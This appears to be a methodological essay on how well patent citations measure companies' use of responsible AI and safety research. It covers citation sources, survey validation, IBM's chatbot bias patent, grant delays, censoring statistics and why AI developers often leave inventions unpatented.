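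A European patent's citation of a safety paper is therefore much weaker evidence that the company knew of the paper. Both large studies of responsible AI research used only US patents, which was sensible for this purpose, although it left out inventions that companies patented only elsewhere. Adding European patents would raise the number of citations, but most of the new ones would come from examiners' searches.

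European examiners also affect the citations in US patents, because applicants pass on their search reports. Alcácer and Gittelman found that about 90% of the citations to foreign patents in their US data were labeled as the applicant's, but their interviews suggested that foreign examiners had found a significant portion of them. Likewise, if a European examiner finds a paper on AI safety and the company's US attorney adds it to the disclosure statement, the citation in the US patent will be labeled as the applicant's.

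### Why an applicant's reference may not be the inventor's

Verluise and colleagues call "applicant" a catch-all label. In 2024 they asked US patent attorneys where the references on disclosure statements come from. The attorneys' answers imply that inventors supply about 50–57% of the cited papers and 20–29% of the cited patents. The rest come from the attorneys, lawyers inside the company or foreign search reports.

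These are attorneys' impressions, and only 92 of the roughly 900 people the survey reached completed it. The averages also give each attorney equal weight, although some file much longer lists than others. If 95 patents cited two papers each and five cited 400 each, the five long lists would contain 91% of the citations, but the five attorneys who wrote them would have little effect on the survey's average.

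Real citation lists also vary greatly in length. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020), in *Patent citations reexamined*, found that a small minority of applications now generate a large majority of patent citations. They also found that citing and cited patents have become considerably less similar in technology on average, as one would expect if long lists contain many marginal references. An examiner told Marx and Fuegi that certain firms routinely list hundreds of non-patent references, and sometimes thousands.

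No inventor is likely to have drawn on a thousand papers for one invention. Most of these lists probably reflect caution, because leaving out a reference can have serious consequences. According to Marx and Fuegi, applicants may also want to impress the examiner with how much earlier work the invention differs from. Verluise and colleagues mention that some may try to overwhelm the patent office so that the references that matter are hard to find.

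Attorneys may also "borrow" papers from the citation lists of related patents, according to Marx and Fuegi's interviews. This saves work and is safe, because a reference that was relevant to one version of an invention may well be relevant to the next. In *Reliance on Science by Inventors*, Marx and Fuegi found that front-page citations are more likely than in-text citations to recur from one patent to another.

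Copying may explain some odd results. The paper with the most front-page citations in Marx and Fuegi's data is a study of tomato genetics, with 4,783. They do not say why, but it seems more likely that plant breeders' attorneys copied the reference from patent to patent than that thousands of inventors each found a use for it. A safety paper could likewise collect dozens of citations because one attorney reused the same list of references.

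Examiners seem to make little use of the references applicants submit. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, studied the examination of more than a thousand applications and were surprised to find that examiners ignored almost all of the applicants' references and relied on those they had found themselves. 271 Patent Blog's *Study* (2010) called the findings "quite disturbing", because patent law assumes that examiners use the applicant's references to judge the invention. IPWatchdog's *The Value of Hidden Citations in Patent Evaluation* (2017) similarly reports that examiners used only 3% of applicants' references in rejections in 2012.

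A paper's appearance on a patent's front page doesn't mean that anyone at the patent office judged it important to the invention. And if an examiner didn't cite a paper, that isn't evidence that the inventor didn't use it. Examiners look for references that already describe what the applicant claims to have invented. The inventor may have learned more from a paper on a different subject, such as a method for measuring bias in translation software that also works on chatbots.

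### What this means for a safety paper on a US front page

If the general figures apply to AI safety papers, there is a 95% chance that a paper listed on the front page of a US patent came from the applicant, and a 50–57% chance that a paper cited by the applicant came from an inventor. The chance that an inventor supplied the paper is therefore about even, at 47–54%. It is probably higher if the patent lists five references and lower if it lists 500.

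If the examiner added the citation, the company may never have heard of the paper before applying. The citation still suggests that the company was working on something related, perhaps a similar technique that its engineers developed independently. That helps show whether companies work on safety problems, but it doesn't show that this company used the paper.

Long lists and copied lists distort the counts in different ways. Ahmed's team counted each paper once, so if an attorney copied a reference into 50 more patents, their figure of 88 cited industry papers would stay the same, but the number of citing patents, 246, would rise by 50. A single very long list could add many papers to the 88 but only one patent to the 246. Long lists could also inflate the count of 97 cited papers that Septiandri and colleagues found.

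Ahmed's count may include university patents, which could also inflate it. Marx and Fuegi found that patents from academic institutions cite 14 papers on average, compared with two for corporate patents. One of their attorneys explained that academic inventors know the literature extremely well and cite it generously.

Attorneys pad their lists with all kinds of papers, which can hide a real gap between fields. Suppose inventors' own references cover 1% of responsible AI papers and 3% of conventional AI papers, a threefold difference. If attorneys' lists add two percentage points to each, the rates become 3% and 5%, and the difference shrinks to 1.7-fold. If attorneys mostly add well-known papers on conventional AI, padding would widen the gap instead. Nobody has measured which happens with AI patents.

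Researchers could remove much of this noise with data they already have by dropping the citations that examiners added, setting aside patents with more than 100 references, and counting a group of related patents as one. Verluise and colleagues used the 100-reference cutoff to check their own results on citations to patents. With only 88 and 97 cited papers to start from, it would also be practical to read the patents and check whether each one lists a safety paper among a handful of references or among hundreds.

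## Whether a citation shows that the research was used

A patent's citations to papers are a weak sign that the company used the research. Industries whose patents cite a lot of public research also report using a lot of it, but among labs in the same industry the relationship is weak. Patent citations also miss some kinds of use more than others, and counting more patents does not correct that.

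### Asking companies what they used

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty, in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, tested citations from one patent to another by surveying inventors. According to *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2012), research by Jaffe's team and others shows that such citations reflect real flows of knowledge but are noisy.

Random errors in patent citations would not invalidate a comparison between fields, but omitting a larger share of one field's papers than of the other's would. Roach and Cohen asked whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

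Roach and Cohen used a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey that asked managers of industrial research labs what share of their projects over the previous three years had used public research, meaning work from universities, government labs and similar institutions. They matched 676 of the labs to patents filed from 1991 to 1993, counting a patent as a lab's own if at least one inventor lived within 35 miles of the lab. They then counted how often those patents cited public research, separating citations to patents from citations to papers and other publications.

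Across industries, the managers' answers and the patents agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 between the share of projects that used public research and the share of patents that cited it. Across individual labs, the correlations between the survey and various citation measures were only 0.14 to 0.23. Among labs in the same industry, the best measure, the number of citations to publications, had a correlation of 0.16 with the survey, so one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

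Citation counts can therefore show that biotechnology firms draw on public research more than most firms do, but they are little help in telling which of two software companies draws on it more. The responsible AI studies compare two research fields that the same companies might cite, and this survey did not test that kind of comparison.

The managers' answers can also be wrong. Managers may forget what their teams used, may never have known, or may want to appear well connected to universities. Errors in their answers probably explain some of the disagreement between the two measures.

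### Use without a citation

Roach and Cohen call it an "error of omission" when a company uses research but does not cite it in its patents. They looked for these errors by checking which uses of public research were associated with higher survey answers but not with more citations.

Patent citations can miss research that reaches a company through private contact. Labs that relied on consulting, contract research or joint projects with academics reported using more public research, but their patents did not cite significantly more of it. A professor may explain a method to a company's engineers without producing anything that a patent could cite.

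Patent citations also missed research that helped a lab finish a project it had already started. Labs that got ideas for new projects from public research made about 21% more citations to publications than other labs. Labs that used public research to complete existing projects did not make significantly more, although earlier work with the same survey found this use at least as important as suggesting new projects. Roach and Cohen's explanation is that a product patent describes what is new about the product and often leaves out the methods that helped create it.

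This explanation matters for safety research, much of which is about checking and correcting systems. Suppose a company's chatbot for insurance claims starts insulting customers, and its engineers fix the problem by using a published method for cleaning the training data. If the company then patents the way the chatbot handles claims, it has no particular reason to mention the cleaning method in the patent.

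The third gap was in basic research, meaning research with no specific commercial aim. Labs that spent more on basic research reported using more public research, but their patents didn't cite more of it. The results of basic research are less likely to meet the legal requirement that an invention be useful, so companies patent them less often.

All of these gaps appeared among labs that held patents. In the full survey of 1,246 labs, about 52% reported using public research, and nearly a quarter of those labs had no patents in which to cite it.

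Roach and Cohen also roughly estimated how much the omissions matter. They built a statistical model of each lab's innovative output, measured by its patents and how often later patents cited them. The model included the lab's citations to publications and the part of the manager's answer that those citations could not explain. The two had roughly equal effects, which suggests that citations alone may understate the influence of public research by about half. This is an illustration from one model, which leaves out the benefits of research to products and processes that companies never patented.

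### Citations without use

The opposite mistake, which Roach and Cohen call an "error of commission", is a citation that reflects something other than use. They measured each lab's general habit of citing by the average number of references on its patents, excluding references to public research. Labs one standard deviation higher on this measure made 70.5% more citations to publications from public research, but their managers did not report using more of it.

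Attitudes to patents and secrecy had smaller effects. Labs that considered patents an effective form of protection cited more publications, and labs that relied on secrecy cited fewer. Neither attitude was related to how much public research a lab's manager reported using. Two companies could therefore make equal use of the same fairness research but have different citation counts because one of them prefers secrecy.

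Among labs that reported the same use of public research, those with more PhD scientists cited many more publications. The extra citations could be another false signal, since academics learn to cite generously. But PhD scientists may know better than their managers which papers a project drew on, in which case the citations are more accurate than the survey. Roach and Cohen lean toward the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

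Removing the examiners' citations doesn't solve the problem. Roach and Cohen tried this for citations to patents, using 351 of the labs that still had patents in 2001, and the match with the survey did not improve. Many of the uninformative citations apparently come from the companies themselves.

### The case for counting citations

Despite these errors, citations to publications are evidence of how much a lab uses public research. Roach and Cohen found that labs whose managers reported more use of public research cited more publications, even after adjusting for industry, research spending, patenting and all the influences above. An increase of one standard deviation in reported use was associated with 20.7% more citations to publications, compared with 8.1% more citations to patents. The association also held for computers, semiconductors and telecommunications as a group, which is the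 closest in the survey to today's AI companies.

In their model of innovation, accounting for the sources of false citations barely changed the estimated effect of public research, but accounting for omissions changed it a great deal. If the same is true of AI patents, citation counts are more likely to understate the influence of research than to exaggerate it.

Patent citations also give a company less reason to exaggerate than a report or survey response about its responsible AI practices. Few people will read the patent, so the company gains little public credit from citing a fairness paper in it. Its lawyers may add unnecessary citations, but they do so for legal reasons and would treat a paper on chip design the same way.

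For these reasons, citations are reasonable evidence that companies at least notice a body of published research, and a rise in citations over many years would be worth taking seriously. They are weaker evidence for Ahmed and colleagues' comparison between responsible and conventional AI. Conventional AI research often supplies the invention itself, such as a faster way to recognize speech. Responsible AI research more often helps a company test or repair something it is already building, which is the kind of use that patents missed in the Carnegie Mellon survey. This difference probably explains at least part of the gap between the fields, though nobody has measured how much.

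### Front-page and in-text citations as evidence

A citation in the body of a patent is better evidence of use than one on the front page, partly because it helps to explain the invention. Bryan and colleagues quote a patent that cites two articles by Higgins and Sharp as describing how to align genetic sequences with a program called CLUSTAL. The citation shows both that the inventors knew of the articles and what the articles are for.

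Inventors also tend to write much of the description themselves, while attorneys concentrate on the claims and the disclosure of prior art. Only 7% of the in-text citations in granted patents were missing from the original application, but applicants can add front-page citations until the patent issues. A front-page citation may therefore name a paper that nobody at the company had read when the inventors did their work.

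Bryan and colleagues checked this reasoning in two ways. First, they took 171 articles from the journal *Nature Biotechnology* that each had a patent based on the same research. Each article's reference list served as a rough record of the research its scientists had used. The average article had about 30 references. On average, 6.9 of them also appeared in the text of the patent, 68% more than the 4.1 that appeared on its front page.

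Much of this advantage comes from the larger number of references in the text. The patents averaged 41.5 references to academic articles in the text and 26.9 on the front page. Dividing the average number of matches by these totals shows that about 17% of the in-text references matched the article's list, only slightly more than the 15% on the front page. The text still leaves out more than three-quarters of the article's sources. Some of those gaps are harmless, since a patent often covers a broader invention than the article and may cite a different paper for the same scientific point.

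The second test is more convincing. Bryan and colleagues went back to the Carnegie Mellon survey and counted by hand the references to journal articles in 6,148 patents from 614 companies. In-text citations predicted the managers' reported use of public research better than front-page citations did in every version of the analysis. This held after they adjusted for differences between industries and for the number of scientists at each company.

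In a sample of 489,346 patents, front-page citations were generally more closely related than in-text citations to signs of a patent's value, such as how often later patents cited it and whether the owner had also sought protection in Europe and Japan. Companies may search the literature more thoroughly when a patent matters to them. If so, a safety paper could appear on the front pages of many valuable patents without having contributed much to the inventions.

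In-text citations miss some of the research that was used, because applicants can explain the background in their own words and don't have to cite anything in the description. They may also want to tell competitors as little as the law allows. But Marx and Fuegi found that front-page citations are more likely to recur from one patent to another, and copied references are poor evidence of what any one inventor read. This is another reason for a study of safety research to start with in-text citations.

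The two large studies of responsible AI don't separate citations in a patent's text from those in its reference list. Septiandri and colleagues relied on reference lists, which are weaker evidence, to identify their 97 cited papers. Ahmed's data include both kinds of citation, but the published totals combine them. Reporting how many of the 88 industry papers are cited in the text of at least one patent would show how much of the count is supported by the stronger evidence.

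### What IBM's patent says and does not say

IBM's chatbot patent, by Rao and colleagues, supports a narrower conclusion than Ahmed and colleagues' claim that it "highlights the importance of responsible AI research in commercial invention."

The patent's first claim covers the test of swapping a word like "daughter" for "son", and changing the model if the chatbot's reading of the sentence shifts too much. Later claims add details, including a comparison of satisfaction between customers whose conversations mentioned a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, and other customers. According to the description, the system can correct the model by suggesting the troublesome sentences as new training examples for people to label, or by changing how much weight the model gives to the protected words and recommending retraining.

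The patent lists eleven publications, all about bias, fairness or ethics in AI. It also lists 28 patents and published applications. The examiner added 16 of those 28 but none of the eleven publications, so the publications came from IBM's side.

The description cites none of the eleven, so a reader has to guess from their subject matter what each contributed. Some seem closely related to the invention. Dixon and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* shares the phrase "unintended bias" with the patent's title, and IBM's chatbot also works by classifying text. Henderson and colleagues' paper is about chatbots and covers bias among other problems.

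Others look more like background. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt and colleagues, is a general work on fairness in prediction, and *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, by Greene and colleagues, is even less related to swapping words in a chat log. An attorney could have listed either as a precaution, without anyone at IBM having used it. A count of cited papers gives all of these references equal weight.

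The list also includes the paper that introduced AI Fairness 360, IBM's own toolkit. A company is likely to know its own research well, so this citation may be more reliable evidence that IBM knew the work it cited. But it can't show that outside research reached IBM. Ahmed and colleagues note that companies tend to cite their own research more, so they count papers from industry and academia separately. Their industry total still combines companies' citations of their own papers with citations of competitors' papers.

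The invention itself is better evidence. IBM paid people to design a way of finding bias in chatbots and paid lawyers to protect it, which shows some commercial interest in the problem whatever the patent cites. Counting patents on safety techniques would capture this interest, and would give different results from counting citations to safety papers. For example, a citation count would miss one US patent on detecting bias in AI services, because its only two non-patent references are an official definition of cloud computing and a paper on "inductive bias", an unrelated technical term for the assumptions that let a program learn from examples.

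### Reading a patent for its purpose

The text of a patent can also show what its owner hoped to do with the research it cites. For example, a paper on recognizing human figures in video may never mention surveillance, but a patent that cites it may describe a camera system that follows people through a building. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Kalluri and colleagues followed computer vision papers into the patents that cite them and found extensive links to surveillance.

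Cao and colleagues (2023) analyzed patent citations to research on human-computer interaction. Ahmed and colleagues cite this study as a precedent for using patents to trace how industry builds on academic work.

The same approach would suit safety research, because companies can use a safety paper for different purposes. Suppose a paper describes inputs that trick an image classifier. One company might cite it in a patent for a car that ignores tampered road signs, and another in a patent for clothing that hides its wearer from cameras. Reading the patents would show, as a citation count would not, that the first company is making its own product safer and the second is selling a way to defeat someone else's.

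Patents need careful reading, though, because applicants describe their inventions broadly to get wide protection. IBM's patent mentions customer support, marketing and decision support as places where companies use chatbots, and says the invention could be hardware, software or a mixture of the two. This wording protects IBM's options but gives little indication of which ones the company planned to pursue. A patent's description shows at most what the company intended, and often includes applications it never seriously considered.

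### Papers that reach patents through other papers

Research can also influence an invention through a chain of papers. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) used these chains to measure how far different fields of science are from patented technology. They measured distance as the number of citations on the shortest path between a paper and a patent. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, and a paper cited by that paper is two steps away.

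Suppose paper A shows how to find the pattern inside a language model that corresponds to a dangerous topic. Paper B cites A and uses such patterns to predict when a model is about to give a harmful answer. Paper C cites B and reduces the computation enough to run the prediction on every message. A company then patents a chatbot filter based on the method and cites C in the patent.

A count of direct citations would include only C. Papers A and B would look unused, even though the filter could not exist without them. Counting indirect citations would include them too, with A three steps from the patent and B two. This is important for safety research because some of it deals with basic questions whose answers other researchers have to develop before engineers can apply them.

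But each extra step weakens the evidence. Paper C might cite B only to contrast their methods, or B might mention A once in a list of related work. If each citation has an even chance of reflecting real reliance, and the chances are independent, the probability that the filter depends on C is 50%, on B 25%, and on A 12.5%.

The number of connected papers also grows quickly with each step. If each of the eleven publications in IBM's patent cites 30 works, and no two of them cite the same work, 330 works are two steps from the patent. At the same rate, 9,900 are three steps away. The real numbers would be lower because papers on the same subject cite many of the same sources, but a few hundred patents could still reach a large part of the field. A measure that connects nearly every paper to some patent can't distinguish research that companies use from research they ignore.

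The content also changes from one paper to the next. Paper A may include a warning that the pattern is unreliable in languages other than English, and that warning may be missing from paper C, which presents a fast and convenient filter. The company would then be using A's discovery without its main safety lesson, and the path of citations would look the same as if the warning had been kept.

Indirect links are therefore most useful for comparing groups of papers. If alignment papers were typically four citations away from a patent and privacy papers only two, that would suggest privacy research is closer to commercial technology. It would not show that any particular alignment paper had influenced a product.

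### From a patent to a product

Even a citation that reflects real use shows only that the research contributed to an invention. The company may never build the invention, and nothing in IBM's patent indicates that IBM did.

Companies may patent things they don't make to stop a competitor from using the idea, or to have something to trade if another company accuses them of infringement. Roach and Cohen mention companies that build up patents for defense or for cross-licensing, in which two companies let each other use their patents. Bryan and colleagues note that some applicants care less about any single patent than about having a large portfolio. Other inventions go unused because, for example, the project was canceled or someone found a better method. Surveys of patent holders in Europe and the United States have found that a large minority of patents are never used commercially.

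This reduces the value of a citation as evidence, but by less when several patents cite the same paper. Suppose that companies use 60% of their patents. A paper cited by one patent would then have a 60% chance of being cited by a patent in use. The 246 patents in Ahmed's count cite 88 industry papers, or about three patents for each paper. With three citing patents, the chance that at least one is in use rises to 94%, if the use of each patent is independent of the others. Three patents from the same project will probably succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower. Even when a company uses a patent, it may have listed the paper without using it.

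Renewal records are a partial check. The owner of a US patent has to pay fees to keep it in force, and Bryan and colleagues used renewal to at least the eighth year as one sign of a patent's value. An owner who stops paying early probably isn't earning much from the invention. Continued payment is harder to interpret, because a company will also pay to keep a patent it uses only to block competitors.

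## Delays and gaps in the citation records

Even when a company uses a safety paper, patents the result and cites the paper, the citation can take more than three years to appear on the patent's front page, and researchers may then fail to match it to the paper. Both problems affect AI safety more than most fields, because much of the work is recent and much of it appears outside journals and conference proceedings.

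### From a paper to a patent count

In December 2022, Anthropic released its paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model using written principles. Suppose engineers at a company that sells a customer service chatbot read the paper immediately. Six months later, they have a new way to check the chatbot's answers against written rules, and six months after that, the company's attorney files a patent application.

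| Date | Step | Months since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | The paper comes out | 0 |
| June 2023 | The company has an invention that draws on it | 6 |
| December 2023 | The company files an application | 12 |
| June 2025 | The USPTO publishes the application | 30 |
| April 2026 | The USPTO grants the patent | 40 |
| 2027 | A dataset covering patents granted in 2026 comes out | 49 or more |

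The USPTO normally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing. The grant date assumes an examination of average length. The office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress in *Statement of John A. Squires* that applications took an average of 27.9 months in February 2026, up from 26.2 months in January 2025. He attributed the increase to a push to clear the oldest cases. A former director, Kappos (2026), reported in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* that the average was 23.3 months in fiscal year 2020.

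The wait may have grown since February. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditors, says it rose 11% between January 2025 and August 2026. If GAO used the same average as Squires, applications now take about 29 months. According to Kappos's figures, the wait for an examiner's first decision has begun to fall, from 22.6 months in fiscal year 2025 to 20.8 months in the first ten months of fiscal year 2026, but the total wait will take longer to fall.

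Many patents take longer to be granted than the average suggests. USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* explains that the usual measure includes abandoned applications and leaves out those with a request for continued examination, which an applicant can file to continue the case after a final rejection. These requests have "ballooned", according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*. Some applications also wait much longer than others for a first decision, and in April the USPTO (2026) was still working to clear those that would otherwise have waited more than 36 months.

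The company could add another year by first filing a provisional application, a placeholder that it must follow with a full application within 12 months. If it had filed the provisional application in December 2023 and the full one a year later, the USPTO would still have published the full application in June 2025, but an average examination would have lasted until April 2027.

### How much recent safety research patents could cite

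A patent granted in early December 2026 after an examination of average length was filed in early August 2024. If the invention took a year to develop, as in the chatbot example, the newest research behind it dates from about August 2023.

ETO found that the number of AI safety articles with an American author grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and the number with a Chinese author by 365%. ETO's table has no yearly totals, but if both numbers grew at a steady rate and kept growing at that rate through 2026, just under half of the American articles and about 29% of the Chinese articles published since 2019 had come out by the end of July 2023. The rest came out too late to contribute to a typical patent granted today. Patents for inventions that build on Anthropic's 2024 interpretability report, for example, would typically be granted in 2027 or 2028.

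Liu, Amdaoud and colleagues (2024) studied quantum cryptography and biotechnology in *Mapping the Links Between Science and Technology With Citations and Semantics*. They found that discoveries influence inventions in their own field sooner than inventions in other fields, and that a field's founding discoveries stay influential for a long time. AI may differ, but if it follows the same pattern, chatbot patents would cite a safety paper years before patents on medical devices or banking software do.

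### Right-censoring

A patent may still cite a 2021 paper that none had cited by the end of 2022. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. The data end too early to distinguish papers that will be cited later from those that never will be. The same problem arises in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the trial stops. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for such trials, handles it by including each patient, or each paper, only for the period in which researchers could observe it.

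Suppose researchers follow 100 papers. Patents cite two of them in the first year, so 98% get through that year without a citation. Another 30 papers then leave observation because they came out only a year before the data end. Of the remaining 68, patents cite two in the second year, so 66 out of 68 get through that year. The estimated share of papers still without a citation after two years is

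0.98 × 66/68 = 95.1%.

Patents had cited four of the 100 papers, so a naive count puts the uncited share at 96%. This treats the 30 newest papers as if they had gone through a second year without a citation, when nobody has observed their second year. Dropping those 30 papers gives an uncited share of 66 out of 70, or 94.3%, but ignores the first year that they did go without a citation.

In general, the estimated share still without a citation at age *t* is

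*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*),

where the product runs over every age up to *t* at which a paper received its first citation. At each of those ages, *dᵢ* is the number of papers that received their first citation and *nᵢ* is the number that were still under observation without one.

The method assumes that the papers that left the analysis would have attracted citations at the same rate as those that stayed. This is doubtful for AI safety, because the newest papers always leave first. Companies may be keener to use a 2022 paper on language models than a 2015 paper on older systems, and then the estimate of future citations would be too low. The estimate might instead be too high. Septiandri and colleagues suggest that researchers may write papers on a popular topic, such as fairness, faster than companies file patents, which would lower each paper's chance of a citation.

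### What "more than eight years" means

Septiandri and colleagues applied the Kaplan-Meier estimator to the 1,747 responsible AI papers they studied. They report that papers take more than eight years on average to reach a patent and one year to reach a code repository. Their abstract gives the time to a patent as "up to 8 years", which describes a maximum rather than an average.

An average delay of more than eight years is hard to reconcile with the data. The papers came out between 2015 and 2022 and the patent data end in 2022, so the team could follow even the oldest papers for only about eight years. The 97 papers that patents cited must all have received their first citation within that time, and the average delay among them must be shorter.

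"On average" most likely refers to a median, the age by which half of all the papers would have a patent citation. The study's chart of the estimates marks this with a line at 50%. Patents had cited only 5.6% of the papers, so the curves probably never reached the line. "More than eight years" would then mean that the median falls after the data end, if half the papers are ever cited.

The repository results fit this reading. The team found that papers on fairness and accountability can take more than five years to reach a repository. These are also the only two of the five topics in which fewer than half the papers had a repository (47.4% and 41.5%).

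If the team could observe each paper for three years on average, the 97 first citations came from about 5,240 years of observation, or roughly 1.9% of papers per year. At that rate, patents would have cited about 14% of the papers after eight years and half of them after 37 years. The real rate probably rises during a paper's first few years, while applications are still at the patent office, so 37 years may be far too long. The eight-year figure mainly reflects the small share of papers that patents cite, so it is a poor guide to how long a company takes to turn a paper into a patent.

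The contrast with repositories needs the same caution. Much of the difference between one year for repositories and eight for patent citations arises because 49% of the papers had a repository and only 5.6% had a patent citation. Authors can also post their own code on the day the paper comes out, without waiting for anyone else to use it.

Researchers could measure the delay more directly by reporting how old each of the 97 papers was when a patent first cited it. Those ages would still underestimate the delay, because slower citations hadn't happened yet. To compare responsible AI with other fields, researchers could count citations over the same period for every paper, such as the first five years after publication, so that a young field doesn't score lower just because its papers are newer.

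### Matching references to papers

Attorneys and examiners type patent references as lines of text, often with a shortened title, missing authors or a spelling mistake. Software has to identify the cited paper before anyone can count the reference.

Septiandri and colleagues matched references to papers in three steps. First, they used a program called Grobid to extract the title and authors from each reference. Then they used a language model to turn the titles into lists of numbers, and kept pairs of titles with nearly identical lists. Finally, they compared the authors' names and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.8. They based this comparison on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another.

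These thresholds can allow for a misspelling and still reject a correct match. "Hendersen" differs from "Henderson" by one letter in nine, a similarity of 0.89 on a common version of the scale, so the software would still match them. But "P. Henderson" and "Peter Henderson" score only 0.73. If the software compared names in that form, it would reject a correct match because the attorney had used an initial. A looser threshold would accept that match, but also more pairs of different people with similar names.

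Title changes can also cause missed matches. Authors often change a paper's title between the first public draft and the conference version, so a patent may cite one title while the researchers' database has the other. The researchers acknowledge that their matching may not be exhaustive and suggest trying other software, including Marx and Fuegi's.

Ahmed's reliance on DOIs probably left out many machine learning papers, because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have mostly published papers without them. FAccT and AIES papers usually have them. This would have excluded many conventional AI papers, making responsible AI look better by comparison. It would also have excluded technical safety papers from the same conferences.

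Changes at the patent office can also affect the record. Squires told Congress that examiners have had to use AI search tools on every application since July 2025, and that AI has led to more foreign prior art in the files. If the tools also find more research papers, citations to safety research could rise without any change in what companies use.

### Preprints, company reports and forum posts

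Ahmed's team left out preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. If the chatbot company's patent cited the Constitutional AI paper, a count like theirs would not include that citation. Septiandri and colleagues could include a preprint if it had public code on Papers With Code, but they also required details such as a venue and an abstract, which reports on company websites often lack.

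Posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss early results, are even easier to miss. They have no DOI, their authors may use pseudonyms, and databases of scientific articles leave them out. Patents can cite such posts, and IBM's chatbot patent lists a blog post. But an attorney may prefer to cite a formal paper, because a web page can change and its original date may be hard to prove.

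Leaving out preprints affects total citation counts more than citation rates. If a study excludes preprints from both the cited papers and its original set of papers, the citation rate for the remaining papers is still correct. That rate misrepresents the whole field only if patents cite preprints more or less often than the remaining papers. This is quite possible in AI safety, since some of the preprints come from companies that build the most advanced models and describe methods those companies developed for their own systems.

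The gap would be fairly easy to reduce. Researchers could search the full text of patents for the titles and web addresses of important safety preprints, company reports and forum posts. The results would probably be few enough for a person to check.

Researchers can also search patents by subject, which doesn't depend on matching references. Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, searched US patents for phrases such as "responsible AI" and "ethical AI". They found 67 and kept 28 after reading them. Some of the others matched only because they contained words like "responsible for AI". The search would also have missed any patent that describes a fairness check without using one of the phrases, so it is better at finding companies that use the field's vocabulary than those that use its methods.

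### Adding applications and foreign patents

Researchers could see inventions about ten months sooner if they counted published US applications as well as granted patents. By December 2026, the USPTO had published most applications filed up to June 2025, whereas a typical patent granted in December 2026 was filed in August 2024. Published applications also include inventions that never receive a patent, because the examiner rejects them or the company gives up. A few applications would still be missing, since a company that isn't seeking protection abroad can ask the USPTO not to publish.

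The drawback of using published US applications is that they have no official list of references, so only citations in the text are available. This may be acceptable for safety research, because in-text citations are better evidence of use and nearly all of them are already in the original application. A study that relies on reference lists would gain very little from using applications. Septiandri and colleagues collected 15 million "patents", nearly twice as many as the USPTO granted between 1980 and 2022, so their data probably already included published applications.

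Foreign patents could also make some citations visible sooner. The European Patent Office usually publishes applications with an examiner's search report, so their references are public well before a patent is granted.

Adding foreign patents can only raise the number of safety papers with at least one citation, but it may lower the share of patents that cite safety research. Liu and colleagues chose US patents partly because US rules require applicants to cite more prior art than other countries' rules do. If a study added a million foreign patents with shorter reference lists, the share could fall even if companies used as much safety research as before.

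Chinese patents would be the most important addition and probably the hardest to make. Researchers at Chinese organizations contributed to 12% of the AI safety articles in ETO's data, a share second only to that of the United States, and Chinese companies may patent an invention only in China. Their patents may give an English paper's title in Chinese, so software that compares English titles would miss the citation. ETO's data also covers only articles in English, so a study that took its list of papers from ETO would miss safety research written in Chinese, even if Chinese patents cited it often.

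## What AI developers patent, publish and keep secret

By July 2026, OpenAI had filed 49 patents and applications of its own, and Anthropic had filed about one. Google, Microsoft, IBM and China's largest technology companies have each filed hundreds on generative AI alone. Patent citation counts therefore mainly measure how large, established companies use safety research, and provide almost no information about OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most advanced models.

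Company size is one cause. Patent law also excludes some kinds of safety work, and developers often have good reasons to keep an invention secret or publish it without seeking a patent.

### Why a company may not patent an invention

A company whose main advantage is knowing how to train a model can lose more than it gains from a patent, because it has to disclose how the invention works. If a developer found a cheaper way to train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, a patent application would normally reveal the method to every rival after 18 months, including those in countries where the developer has no patent.

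A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because the finished model may not show how it was trained. The owner would need some reason to suspect a rival before asking a court to order the rival to hand over its records. By contrast, anyone with an account can see that a rival's chatbot has copied a new editing window.

A US patent often costs more than $10,000 in attorneys' fees. That may deter a small start-up, but not a company that spends billions on computing. For large developers, delay is a bigger problem than cost. An application takes more than two years on average, and by then the developer may have replaced its model several times.

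The main alternative to patenting is secrecy. A trade secret needs no application and lasts as long as the company can keep it, but it gives no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery independently. Some companies rely on speed instead and expect to have something better by the time others catch up.

A developer that only wants to be free to use its own method can also post a paper, because nobody else can patent the method once it is public. The developer may still be able to patent it in the US, where inventors have a year after their own publication to file, but European law generally gives them no such period.

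Developers have a further reason to publish safety research. A developer that worries about accidents at other companies will want those companies to copy its safety methods. If they do, the research has succeeded, but there may be no patent to show it.

### How often companies patent what they invent

The best-known figures on patent propensity, the share of inventions that companies choose to patent, come from the same 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey that Roach and Cohen used. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) that manufacturers sought patents on about half of their new products and just under a third of their new processes. In most industries, managers considered secrecy and being first to market more effective than patents.

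The lower figure is probably the better guide to safety research, because much of that research consists of ways to train and test a model. These methods are closer to a manufacturer's production process than to the product it sells.

Fontana and colleagues found a much lower figure in *Reassessing patent propensity* (2013). They looked for US patents matching the 1977 to 2004 winners of the R&D 100 Awards, an annual American prize for significant new products, and found them for only about one in ten. Managers had estimated a share of everything their labs invented, whereas Fontana's team counted prize-winning products that they could link to a patent. They would have missed patents that described a product in other words.

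Neither study focused on software. In the 2008 Berkeley Patent Survey, nearly two-thirds of about 700 software entrepreneurs said they had no patents and were not seeking any. All of these figures predate modern AI, so they support only the general point that companies often leave inventions unpatented and software start-ups do so more than most.

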